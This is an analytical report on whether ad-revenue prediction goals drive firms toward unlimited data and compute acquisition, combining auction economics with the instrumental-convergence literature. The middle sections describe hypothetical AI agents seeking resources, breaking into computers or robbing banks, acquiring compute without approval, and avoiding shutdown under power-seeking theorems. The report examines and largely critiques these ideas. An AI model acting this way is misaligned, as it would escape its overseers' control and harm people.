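# Do commercial prediction objectives create real pressure toward unbounded data and compute acquisition?

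## What the question asks and how predictions earn money

Several of the largest internet companies offer search, video or social networking for free and earn most of their money from advertisers. An advertiser pays for the chance that someone will click on an ad, install an app or buy something, and that chance is worth more when the company can predict who is likely to do so. These companies therefore predict behaviour with statistical models, which they fit to records of past behaviour and run on large numbers of specialised chips. A prediction objective is a goal that a company pursues by predicting what people will do, such as maximising ad revenue.

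In September 2024 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, reported on the data practices of nine social media and video companies. According to a summary in the trade publication Retail TouchPoints, the staff said that many of these firms' business models reward the mass collection of user data, mainly for targeted advertising. This report is about the stronger claim that a firm paid for its predictions will always want more data and computing power, without limit. Whether that is true depends on how better predictions earn money, how much additional data or chips improve the predictions, and how much those additions cost.

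### One ad auction, step by step

Suppose someone searches Google for "pizza delivery". According to Google's *The ad auction*, the system finds ads whose keywords match the phrase closely enough and discards any that cannot run, for instance because they target another country. It then removes ads below a minimum standard of quality and ranks the rest. It repeats this process for each search.

The company uses predictions to order the ads. Each advertiser has entered a bid, the most it will pay for one click. Advertisers pay only for clicks, so an ad that nobody clicks earns the company nothing, however high its bid. The company therefore needs to multiply each bid by the ad's click-through rate, the share of its showings that end in a click. It cannot know beforehand whether this person will click, so it uses a predicted rate.

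Suppose two ads compete for one space. Ad A bids $2 a click, and 1% of the people who see it click. Ad B bids $1, and 3% click. Over a thousand showings, A gets 10 clicks, worth $20, and B gets 30 clicks, worth $30. If the company's model wrongly predicts a 1.5% click rate for B, B's score falls to 1.5 cents a showing against A's 2 cents. A gets the space, and the company earns $20 instead of $30. The company may not notice the loss, because it never sees how often people would have clicked on B. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024), a paper by researchers at Google and Stanford, formally defines this kind of loss as the auctioneer's "regret", which is the revenue it could have earned had it known the true click rates, minus the revenue it did earn.

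The $30 assumes that B pays its full bid, which is usually too simple. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, describe the rule that Google adopted in 2002: the winner pays the smallest amount per click that still keeps it ahead of the next ad. B needs a score just above A's 2 cents, and at a 3% click rate 67 cents a click will do it, so a thousand showings bring in about $20. With the mistaken 1.5% forecast A wins, pays $1.50 a click, and brings in $15. The error still costs money, but $5 instead of $10. (Google's current formula has more parts. Google lists the quality of the landing page and the closeness of the contest among the factors, and says that advertisers often pay less than their bid.)

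Under this pricing rule, an error can also increase the company's revenue. If the model overrates the losing ad, predicting a 1.4% click rate for A, then B still wins but must pay 93 cents a click to stay ahead, and the company collects $28 by overcharging B. This is one reason why ranking the ads correctly isn't enough. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes the model behind Google's search ads, gives the example of the query "yarn for sale", for which one shop's ad might have a predicted click rate of 15.3% and another's 10.4%. Both predictions affect the price, so both have to be calibrated, meaning that about 15.3% of the showings given a 15.3% prediction should end in a click. The system also needs the value of each ad by itself to decide when to show no ad at all.

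Many advertisers care less about clicks than about conversions, the actions they want people to take, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Under one arrangement in Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation, the advertiser enters a value for the action, and Meta's system bids on each impression (one showing of an ad to one person) on the advertiser's behalf. The predicted chance of the action sets the bid as well as the ranking, so the system bids more when the action is more likely. If a sign-up is worth $20, a bid at full value is 4 cents for a person with a 0.2% predicted chance of signing up and 10 cents for a person with a 0.5% chance.

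Better predictions don't always increase revenue. Suppose two advertisers, one selling hiking boots and the other ballet shoes, each bid $1 a click. Half the audience are hikers, who click on the boot ad 3% of the time and the shoe ad 1% of the time. The other half are dancers, whose rates are reversed. A model that can't distinguish the two groups predicts a 2% click rate for both ads. The ads tie, so the winner pays its full $1 bid, and a thousand showings produce 20 clicks and $20. A model that can distinguish them shows each group the ad it is more likely to click, which raises clicks to 30. But the winner now needs to pay only 33 cents a click to beat the runner-up, so revenue falls to $10. If winners paid their own bids, revenue would rise to $30 instead.

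In *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, Badanidiyuru (2026) examines when a better prediction model can lower revenue in auctions where software bids for the advertisers. He calls a model better if it splits the audience into finer groups and predicts the correct average for each. Of the auction formats he studied, only one guarantees that a better model never lowers revenue. In that format, winners pay their own bids, advertisers aim at a target average cost per conversion, and nobody has a fixed budget. Budgets remove the guarantee because, for example, an advertiser may spend everything on the most likely buyers and stop bidding for the rest. So evidence that more data improves accuracy doesn't establish that it also raises revenue.

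### Where data and compute enter

The predicted rates come from a model, which is first trained and then run. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its forecasts fit recorded outcomes as closely as possible. When the trained model is run (called "inference" or "serving"), it takes in the facts of a new case and returns a forecast.

The model uses data both in training and when it runs. For the search-ad model that Anil and colleagues describe, a training example is an ad shown for a query, together with whether a click followed. By 2022 the model had billions of weights and trained on more than a hundred billion examples. When it runs, it takes in facts about the current search, which Google says include the search terms, the person's location and device, the time, and other signals about the user. "More data" can therefore mean more past examples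 or more facts about each person, and these may differ in value. The age of the data also matters, because click rates change over time. Google's engineers feed the model examples in the order in which they occurred and keep training it as new ones arrive, so it depends on new data as well as stored data.

In contextual advertising, the company chooses an ad from the page, query or conversation at hand, without using the person's history. Behavioural advertising uses records of what the person did before, and these records are of three kinds. First-party data are what a company records on its own service, such as searches on Google or likes on Instagram. Offsite data are records of what people do on other companies' sites and apps, which those companies send to an ad platform. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) gives games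 played and purchases made on other websites as examples, and announces that Meta will use such records to choose posts and AI responses as well as ads. Instagram says partners also report some purchases made in person. Brokered data come from data brokers, which California's privacy regulator defines in CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* as businesses that knowingly collect and sell the personal information of consumers with whom they have no direct relationship. The kind depends on who holds the record, so a shoe purchase is first-party data for the shop and becomes offsite data once the shop passes it to Meta.

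Compute, meaning the chips and the calculations they do to train and run models, is also needed in both phases. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes a large ad model that trains on several thousand of the latest graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most used for AI). Its inputs include people's activity histories, their locations and the content of the ads. Once a model is running, each request takes little compute, but there are a great many requests. The Google model had to answer well over 100,000 a second in 2022, so a slightly heavier calculation per request meant a much larger total.

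Time is the other constraint, because the ads have to be chosen while the page loads. Meta (2024) describes a first stage that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, so that larger models need to rank only those. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a later system that moves part of the work out of the live auction. One model processes a person's long history ahead of time and stores a compact summary. A lighter model then combines that summary with the latest signals and the available ads within milliseconds. The first model doesn't have to meet the time limit, but its chips still cost money. Spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres, is called capital expenditure.

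### Marginal and total value

*Appendix T Principles for evaluating data remedies*, from a study by the UK's competition authority, attributes the value of data to the better decisions they make possible. The value to a firm of acquiring more data depends on how much they would improve its next decision, which can be very little even when the firm's data as a whole are very valuable.

Suppose a firm's first thousand chips add $100 million a year to its revenue, and each further thousand adds half as much as the one before. If a thousand chips cost $10 million a year, the firm should buy four thousand, because the fourth thousand adds $12.5 million and the marginal return on a fifth would be only $6.25 million. The total value of the four thousand chips is $187.5 million a year, so losing them would be a disaster, even though buying more would lose money. Similarly, an experiment that takes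 away all of a firm's tracking data measures something close to the data's total value, but is weak evidence about the marginal return on collecting more.

Returns that shrink in this way are called diminishing returns. Saturation is the point beyond which more data or compute adds practically nothing, and the firm in the example stops buying well before that point. Returns to data means how much prediction quality or revenue rises as data are added. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute.

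### Four meanings of "unbounded"

People who call a firm's demand for data or compute unbounded may mean quite different things, and the same evidence can support one of these claims and refute another.

In the most literal sense, unbounded acquisition means that at today's prices the next unit of data or compute always brings in more than it costs, so only a lack of supply limits what the firm buys. Evidence for this would be marginal returns that stay above the price however much the firm already has. A firm that declines to buy more at the going price, or throws away usable data because storing and processing it costs too much, is evidence against it. Two common observations are weaker evidence than they seem. Steady improvement with scale shows that a firm hasn't reached saturation, but a model would also improve as the firm bought chips toward a finite target. A firm that complains of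 a chip shortage may also have a finite target it hasn't reached.

Another possibility is finite but growing demand, where the firm wants a limited amount at today's prices but that limit rises over time. In the example, if the price of a thousand chips falls to $5 million, or the ad market doubles and every gain doubles with it, the firm buys five thousand chips instead of four thousand. Purchases that follow prices, revenue and new techniques would support this reading. Purchases that kept climbing while all of these stayed the same, or that stayed flat as chips got cheaper and markets grew, would count against it. Rising capital expenditure doesn't distinguish this kind of firm from one with no stopping point, because both can buy more every year.

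A firm is stockpiling if it keeps data or compute for which it has no present use, whatever the quantity. Evidence of this would be records that no model or product uses and no law requires, or chips that stand idle for long periods beyond what a reserve for busy hours would explain. Routine deletion and heavily used chips would be evidence against it. The FTC staff found that the companies they studied could keep large amounts of data indefinitely, including data from brokers and data about people who never used their services. This shows that the firms were able to stockpile, but not that the data sat unused. Stockpiling can also be sensible if storage is cheap and next year's model might need the records, so a stockpile alone doesn't show that a firm has stopped pursuing profit.

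The last and most alarming meaning is acquisition that continues even when it sacrifices profit or breaks the law. A firm would be sacrificing profit if it kept acquiring while forecasting that the purchases would never pay for themselves. A loss in hindsight isn't enough evidence, since firms often misjudge markets, and neither is a loss this year that managers expect to recover later. A company that collects data illegally because it expects the fine to be smaller than the revenue is undeterred by the law, but it is still maximising profit, and a large enough fine should change its behaviour. If it continues when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, something other than profit is driving it. Firms that cut back when costs or penalties rise are evidence against this kind of acquisition.

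### The company and the model

In all four cases a company does the acquiring, and its goal is easy to confuse with its model's. Google wants revenue, while the click model that Anil and colleagues describe is trained only to assign high probabilities to clicks that happened and low ones to clicks that didn't. That objective doesn't include money, and the model can't buy chips or request another year of search records. Engineers and managers can, and they weigh each gain in accuracy against the cost of training and running the model. Any pressure towards more data therefore works through them, their budgets, and the investors and competitors they respond to.

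Automated bidding software comes a little closer to having a commercial goal of its own. It acts on its forecasts to pursue conversions within limits set by an advertiser, but it can only bid. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a bank account. If instructed to make money, it might seek data or compute as an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps to reach another goal, and it might be able to get them without a manager's approval. A company's purchases, however large, are poor evidence of what such an agent would do, because the agent may not face the budgets and approvals that shape those purchases.

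## Arguments that a revenue goal leads to open-ended acquisition

People give two different reasons for expecting a revenue goal to lead to open-ended acquisition. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that almost any goal, including revenue, gives an agent a reason to gather resources. Critics of the technology industry argue more narrowly that firms that sell predictions must keep collecting data to stay ahead of competitors.

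### Resources as a means to almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Nearly every goal takes space, time, energy and matter, and a system with more of these can usually achieve its goal more fully. The system will therefore try to get more of them, and it has no reason to avoid harming others unless its goal includes one. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies this to the robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. If the goal is ad revenue instead of chess wins, and the useful resource is click records instead of books,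 the same reasoning becomes an argument that a revenue goal leads to data acquisition.

The argument shows that resources are useful, but not that more of them are always worth getting. The 2013 essay itself contains a reason to stop. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system divides its resources so that a little more would do equal good in every part of the system. He applies this to resources such as memory and hardware inside one machine, but it works just as well for a company's budget. If another million dollars of chips would add less revenue than another million spent on salespeople, the company should hire the salespeople.

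In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) makes the argument more general and pays more attention to what an agent gives up to get resources. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resources are one of his examples. He thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals could seek unlimited resources even if it only wanted to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count. Each check would be worth far less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as getting the resources didn't require giving up anything that mattered to it and it had nothing better to do.

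Bostrom expects self-copying space probes to make acquiring resources very easy, since an agent could build one successful probe and let its copies colonise much of the universe. But he says that further acquisition may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack technology that makes it this easy, or that compete with others of similar power. Both exceptions apply to Google and Meta, which pay a great deal for chips and electricity and compete with each other for advertisers.

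He similarly concedes that a fact is worth nothing to an agent if it will never change any of the agent's decisions, and that an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes time to acquire or space to store. If an ad company already knows that someone is shopping for hiking boots, a second record of the same search may not change which ad it shows.

### When more resources do hurt

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument mathematically, using a world made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines what it can do there. Its score is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Resources are "never detrimental" in this model, because an agent with more of them can still do everything it could do with fewer.

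Their main theorem concerns a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. Suppose the agent has a plan for that region that uses some spare resources for a while, then returns them all with extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and give the example of solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. An agent that cares only slightly about the region will do the same if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

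The theorem is therefore about acquisitions that pay for themselves, and a company's purchases may not. A firm with $10 million can keep the money or spend it on a thousand chips. The chips would let it do some new things, but it could no longer do everything it could have done with the money. In the earlier example, the firm would accept a fifth batch of a thousand chips as a gift if they cost nothing to run, but it would lose money by buying them. Even free data can hurt a firm, because the firm has to store and protect them and may be fined if they leak.

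Counting only the purchases that earn back their price repairs the argument. It then holds for any profit-maximising firm, but it no longer implies that acquisition goes on forever. Whether it does depends on how fast the gains shrink, which a later section models. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy example, the agent scores points by switching bits from 0 to 1, and it gets the energy for this by burning bits in a region it doesn't value. It burns almost all of them, provided that enough bits elsewhere start at 0, because the energy is useful only for switching those bits.

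Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the effort of acquiring resources matters. They write that anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to leave humans alone must argue that the resources it could strip from Earth aren't worth the effort of taking them. They find this implausible, given how much energy there is in sunlight and plant life. That may be right about such a machine, but a company buying chips has an actual price to compare with the revenue it expects.

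### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a more general result without assuming anything about resources. They use a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most discounted reward. They define the power that a state *s* gives the agent as

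$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for the state it is in, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. Power therefore measures how well the agent could do from *s* if its goal might be almost anything. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

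The proofs work by counting. Suppose an agent that goes left must stay in one place, while an agent that goes right can choose between two places to stay. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these places in six orders. The highest reward is on the left in two orders and on the right in four, so an agent that cares about long-run reward should usually go right. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since an agent that is shut down stays shut down, most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the bound for one small environment from at least half of the arrangements to at least three-quarters.

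Turner and colleagues conjecture, but their theorems do not show, that agents which value the future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources. Their proofs assume that the agent behaves optimally and can see the whole state of its world, and they give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They count every arrangement of rewards equally, although they point out that designers usually try to choose a good one.

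This last point matters most for a revenue goal. The theorems help to predict an agent whose goal is unknown, but we already know that an ad company wants to make money from ads. Even if most rearrangements of that goal favour keeping options open, the goal itself might not. It also isn't clear that buying a data centre keeps options open. A firm can turn cash into chips, salaries or dividends, but it can't easily turn used chips back into the same amount of cash. If it cared only about keeping its options open, it might do better to hold the cash.

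### How much convergence predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence thesis. He considers an agent with random preferences, unbiased towards any particular outcome, choosing between two options. If one option lets the agent produce every combination of probabilities that the other does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that option extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might extend an agent's range in this way, but he calls the connection "tenuous" because it assumes that these resources help with every possible goal.

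Tarsney proves that when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do, no measure of power can rank all of an agent's options and still predict which it will probably choose. Predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of an outcome of its choice to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first option, because it can rule out the bad outcome. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second, because the first gives that outcome only an 11% chance.

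Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome can satisfy nearly any preference. It is much less informative about agents with many competitors, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other good things. Companies are clearly in this second situation.

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that an agent with random desires would favour choices that leave less to chance and would tend to preserve its present desires, but he doesn't think it would have better than even odds of seeking resources. One objection is that his models don't include actions like gathering something now to use later, which is the case that matters here.

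Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. He agrees that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may pass up a resource it could use.

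Thorstad also criticises Turner and colleagues' counting method. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. On this reasoning, engineers could easily make agents safe by adding a Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see that these states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This seems a strong objection to the counting, but it doesn't refute the simpler point that money and computers help with most things.

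His remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's values on paper doesn't show what it will do with the values it has. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could have had the opposite preference, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but neither fact makes the person likely to rob her. For an agent trained to make money, what else the training taught it to value matters more.

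Most of Thorstad's paper is about whether AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A company could acquire data and compute endlessly without anything so extreme, so an argument could fail to show that AI agents would seek that much power and still be right about the company. But his point that an agent can have a use for data and still decline to get them also applies here. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do with a real budget, though, and a later section describes more direct tests.

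### Firms that sell predictions

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is the best-known argument that selling predictions in particular leads to endless collection. Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, begins with Google in the early 2000s. Google already used records of searches to improve its results, and it found that it could also use them to predict which ads people would click. Zuboff calls the data that a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its service "behavioural surplus". Advertisers pay for good predictions, and more data improve the predictions, so she thinks the company has to keep increasing its supply. She calls this the extraction imperative and says that it creates economies of scale. (Economists normally use the phrase for unit costs that fall as output rises, whereas Zuboff is mainly concerned with the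 volume of data that accurate predictions require.)

Zuboff argues that as companies compete to predict better, a large volume of data is no longer enough. Under what she calls the prediction imperative, they also need economies of scope, which come from more varied data. They follow people from the web into streets and homes, and try to infer their moods and personalities as well as their interests. They then seek economies of action by influencing what people do, because that is the surest way to predict it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players to real places. Businesses could pay to become destinations, so the game's developer could sell visits that the game helped to cause.

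The argument about scale has the same gap as Omohundro's, since better predictions may not earn enough to pay for the extra data. They can also reduce revenue in some auctions, as Badanidiyuru's work on automated bidding showed. The argument about scope is harder to answer. A tenth year of search records may add almost nothing while a first year of location records adds a lot, so a company could exhaust one kind of data after another and always have a reason to look for the next. But it still has to pay to collect each new kind, and it may run out of new kinds that help to predict purchases. Economies of action could reduce the need for data, because a company that can cause a visit has less need to forecast it, but the company may also need more data to learn which interventions work.

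Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, reviewed the book in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019). He objected that Zuboff's imperatives largely redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. He thought ordinary capitalist competition explains it well enough, because companies collect data when this helps them make profits and hold off rivals. If so, a company should lose interest in data when something else pays better, such as subscriptions or hardware. Zuboff's account explains why these particular firms compete over data, but it doesn't show that the competition has no limit.

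Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, puts more weight on monopoly in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He argues that regulators failed to stop the largest companies from buying their competitors, which left users with few alternatives and gave the companies the political influence to resist privacy laws. He also thinks Zuboff takes the industry's sales pitch too seriously. He says much of what looks like persuasion is just finding likely buyers, like advertising nappies on a maternity ward. He argues that companies collect too much data partly because storage is cheap and the penalties for leaks are small, and partly because their managers also believe the sales pitch.

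### Collecting because others do

The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue in *Seeing Like a Market* (2017) that modern organisations are under a "data imperative" to collect as much data as they can, whether or not they know what to do with them. Managers copy other organisations, follow prevailing ideas of good management, and assume the data will eventually prove valuable. Unlike Zuboff's argument, this one doesn't depend on whether more data improve predictions. A hospital or a retailer might collect data for the same reason as an ad platform, so the revenue goal would explain only part of the accumulation.

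Imitation could also have limits. A manager can easily approve another database when storage is cheap and every competitor has one, but the decision gets harder to defend as the price rises. So the argument is more convincing for records that a company can easily log than for data centres that cost billions of dollars.

Jathan Sadowski, who studies the political economy of technology, argues in *When Data Is Capital* (2019) that firms treat data as a form of capital and accumulate it much as they accumulate money. Data can help a firm target customers, run its systems more efficiently or raise the value of its assets, so the firm can often turn data into profit. Sadowski draws on Marx's account of capitalism, in which the purpose of investing money is to end up with more money, a process with no natural end. He thinks something similar drives data collection.

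Even if a firm wants to accumulate capital forever, it doesn't have to accumulate every form of it. A firm that earns 3% on additional data and 8% on additional warehouses should build warehouses. Sadowski's argument leads to endless data collection only if the return on data stays competitive or firms value data apart from any return.

### What could contradict each argument

Some of these arguments imply that acquisition has no stopping point at today's prices, while others imply finite but growing demand or stockpiling. The table applies each argument to companies, although Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about AI systems.

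| Argument | What it predicts for companies | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omohundro, if cost is left out | No stopping point at today's prices | Firms decline usable data or chips at the going price |
| Bostrom, including his exceptions | Finite demand while resources are costly and rivals strong | Firms in this position keep buying whatever the price |
| Zuboff | No stopping point, as new kinds of data replace exhausted ones | Firms abandon useful kinds of data because they cost too much |
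| Morozov | Finite but growing demand that follows profit | Firms keep adding data when other investments clearly pay better |
| Doctorow | Stockpiling where penalties and competition are weak | Firms collect and keep just as much after penalties rise or rivals appear |
| Fourcade and Healy | Stockpiling across many industries | Firms collect only what they have a use for and routinely delete the rest |
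| Sadowski | Continuing accumulation, including stockpiling | Firms shift investment away from data when the returns fall |

The power-seeking theorems aren't in the table because they make no clear prediction about a company whose goal is already known. Few of the arguments predict that a company will sacrifice profit to acquire more data or compute. Fourcade and Healy's comes closest, since a firm that copies its competitors might keep paying for data that it doesn't expect to use profitably.

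Rising spending is consistent with nearly all of these arguments, so how companies respond to changes in prices, penalties or competition is better evidence for deciding between them. If Morozov is right that competition drives data collection, a company should collect more when it faces a strong new rival. Doctorow's view that monopoly protects data collection implies that the company should collect less, at least if users can leave for a service that tracks them less.

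## How much data and compute a profit-maximising firm would buy

Arguments about instrumental goals and extraction imperatives mostly leave open at what point another unit of data or compute stops paying for itself. Given a formula for how the gains shrink, basic calculus gives that point and shows how it moves when chips get cheaper or the ad market grows.

### Three ways for returns to shrink

Let V be the yearly revenue at stake, D the quantity of data or compute the firm holds, and p the yearly cost of holding one unit. Bad predictions lose the firm part of V, and a larger D reduces the loss. The firm wants the lost revenue plus the bill, p times D, to be as small as possible. At the best quantity, D*, one more unit would recover exactly its own price. (This treats extra revenue as profit, which is roughly right for ads, since showing a well-chosen ad costs about as much as showing a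 badly chosen one.)

One possibility is that every unit removes the same percentage of whatever loss remains. If the loss starts at a fraction B of V, it falls to VB·e^(−kD), where k is roughly the share that each unit removes. The next unit recovers kVB·e^(−kD), and setting this equal to p gives

$$D^*=\frac{\ln(kVB/p)}{k}$$

The amount the firm buys depends on the logarithm of the price, so even a large price cut adds little. This is why, in the earlier example, halving the price of chips raised the firm's purchases only from four thousand to five thousand.

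Returns can also shrink more slowly. Under a power law, it takes a doubling of D, and not just one more unit, to remove a fixed percentage of the loss. The lost revenue is VB·D^(−β), where a larger β means a faster fall. The next unit recovers βVB·D^(−β−1), so

$$D^*=\left(\frac{\beta VB}{p}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of D adds the same amount of money. The total gain is aV·ln D and the next unit adds aV/D, so

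$$D^*=\frac{aV}{p}$$

Suppose V is $100 billion and each doubling of D adds 1% of V, or $1 billion a year. A doubling raises ln D by 0.693, so a must be 0.0144. The firm should spend pD* = aV, or about $1.44 billion a year. This amount doesn't depend on the price of chips, so if the price halves, the firm should buy twice as many.

The table compares the three curves for a firm with V at $100 billion. B is 10%, k is 0.01, β is 0.1, and one unit is a thousand chips.

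| Curve | Best quantity at $10 million a unit | Best quantity at $5 million a unit | Yearly spending before and after the price cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 230 units | 300 units | $2.30 billion, then $1.50 billion |
| Power law | 66 units | 124 units | $0.66 billion, then $0.62 billion |
| Logarithmic | 144 units | 289 units | $1.44 billion, then $1.44 billion |

The absolute numbers depend on constants chosen for the example, so only the responses to the price cut are worth comparing. On all three curves, the firm buys a finite quantity as long as the price is above zero.

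Diminishing returns therefore limit how much the firm wants at any given moment but not over time, because on each curve the best quantity grows without end as the price falls towards zero. Suppose the logarithmic firm's revenue doubles every five years and the price of compute halves every two years. After ten years, V is four times as large and the price is 1/32 of what it was, so the firm wants 128 times as much compute.

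The firm's spending would have risen only fourfold, in line with its revenue. This gives a rough test for real companies. If a company's spending on data and chips grows much faster than the revenue that depends on them, falling prices alone can't explain it under any of these curves. A new technique may have made the returns steeper, or the company may be investing in a business that doesn't earn much yet, making a mistake, or competing in a way these formulas leave out.

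### Data that cost users more than they cost the firm

In these formulas p is the price the firm pays, which may be much less than the harm its collection does. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains why, using a model in which one person's data reveal things about others. It starts with two users, here called Ann and Ben, who are so alike that a platform can learn nearly everything about either one from the other's data. Knowing everything about a user is worth 1 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at 0.5, so the platform can always afford to buy her data. Ben then has almost no privacy left to protect, so he will sell his own data for next to nothing even if he cares a great deal about privacy. But Ben's data also expose Ann, so she can't charge much either.

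The platform gets both sets of data at a price near zero, but the low price doesn't mean that Ben was indifferent to losing his privacy. If he values his privacy at 3, the platform gains about 2 and the users together lose about 3.5.

In the same example, the platform learns almost nothing from Ben's data that it couldn't learn from Ann's, yet it benefits from collecting Ben's data because otherwise it would have to pay Ann about 0.5. So a platform can have a reason to gather records that barely improve its predictions. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices and may leave people worse off.

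This makes p small, and on a logarithmic curve a firm wants ten times as much data when the price falls to a tenth. But in this model the platform's revenue depends on how accurately it estimates each user's type, and that accuracy has a limit, so even free data can add only a finite amount of revenue.

### Data and compute that raise each other's value

D is a single quantity in the formulas, but a firm buys both data and compute, and each can make the other more useful. Suppose doubling its data would add $100 million a year, doubling its compute would add the same, and doubling both would add $400 million, because a larger model can learn more from the extra records. If each doubling costs $150 million a year, neither is worth buying alone, but buying both earns a profit of $100 million a year. Cheaper chips can therefore make a firm want more data even when data are no cheaper.

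Whether a firm ever stops buying data and compute depends on how much the gain grows when it increases both together. If doubling both always at least doubled the gain, a firm that found the first doubling profitable would find every later one profitable too. If each doubling less than doubles the gain, the firm still stops, but later than it would if the value of each input didn't depend on the other.

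### Data that lead to more data

A firm gets much of its data by serving customers, which creates a feedback loop. Better predictions improve the product, which attracts more use and produces more data. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish across-user learning, where a search engine learns from everyone's clicks and improves for everyone, from within-user learning, where a music service learns one listener's taste and improves mainly for that listener. In both cases, a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, and a smaller rival can catch up if the curve flattens early.

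Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't* quotes Hagiu as writing that executives who expect this loop to marginalise their competitors are "usually wrong". Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, add that data usually lock in customers less than ordinary network effects do. (An ordinary network effect is the kind a telephone network has, where each new user makes the service more useful to the others.)

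The loop between sales and data needn't grow without limit. In a simple model from *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020), output is proportional to labour and to data raised to a power, η, and each sale produces one piece of data. If η is 0.1 and a firm hires 1% more workers, output rises by 1%. The extra sales bring 1% more data, which raises output by another 0.1%, and the next round adds 0.01%. The total increase is 1/(1−η)%, or about 1.11%, so the loop makes growth more valuable, but its effect soon fades. Output would grow without limit only if η were 1 or more.

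Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, model how a firm accumulates data from its first sales onwards. In each period the firm guesses the best way to make its product, and the further off the guess is, the worse the product. The best method drifts over time, and each sale gives the firm a noisy signal of what it will be next. A firm with more sales therefore guesses more accurately, makes a better product and sells even more.

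When a firm has little data, this loop can outweigh diminishing returns for some values of the model's parameters, so the firm's knowledge grows at an increasing rate. At that stage, a firm that stops when the next unit would lose money may stop too early, because later units may more than make up for the early losses. A new firm may therefore sensibly sell at a loss to get data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it turned a large profit. Firms also have a reason to offer apps for free, since users provide data in return.

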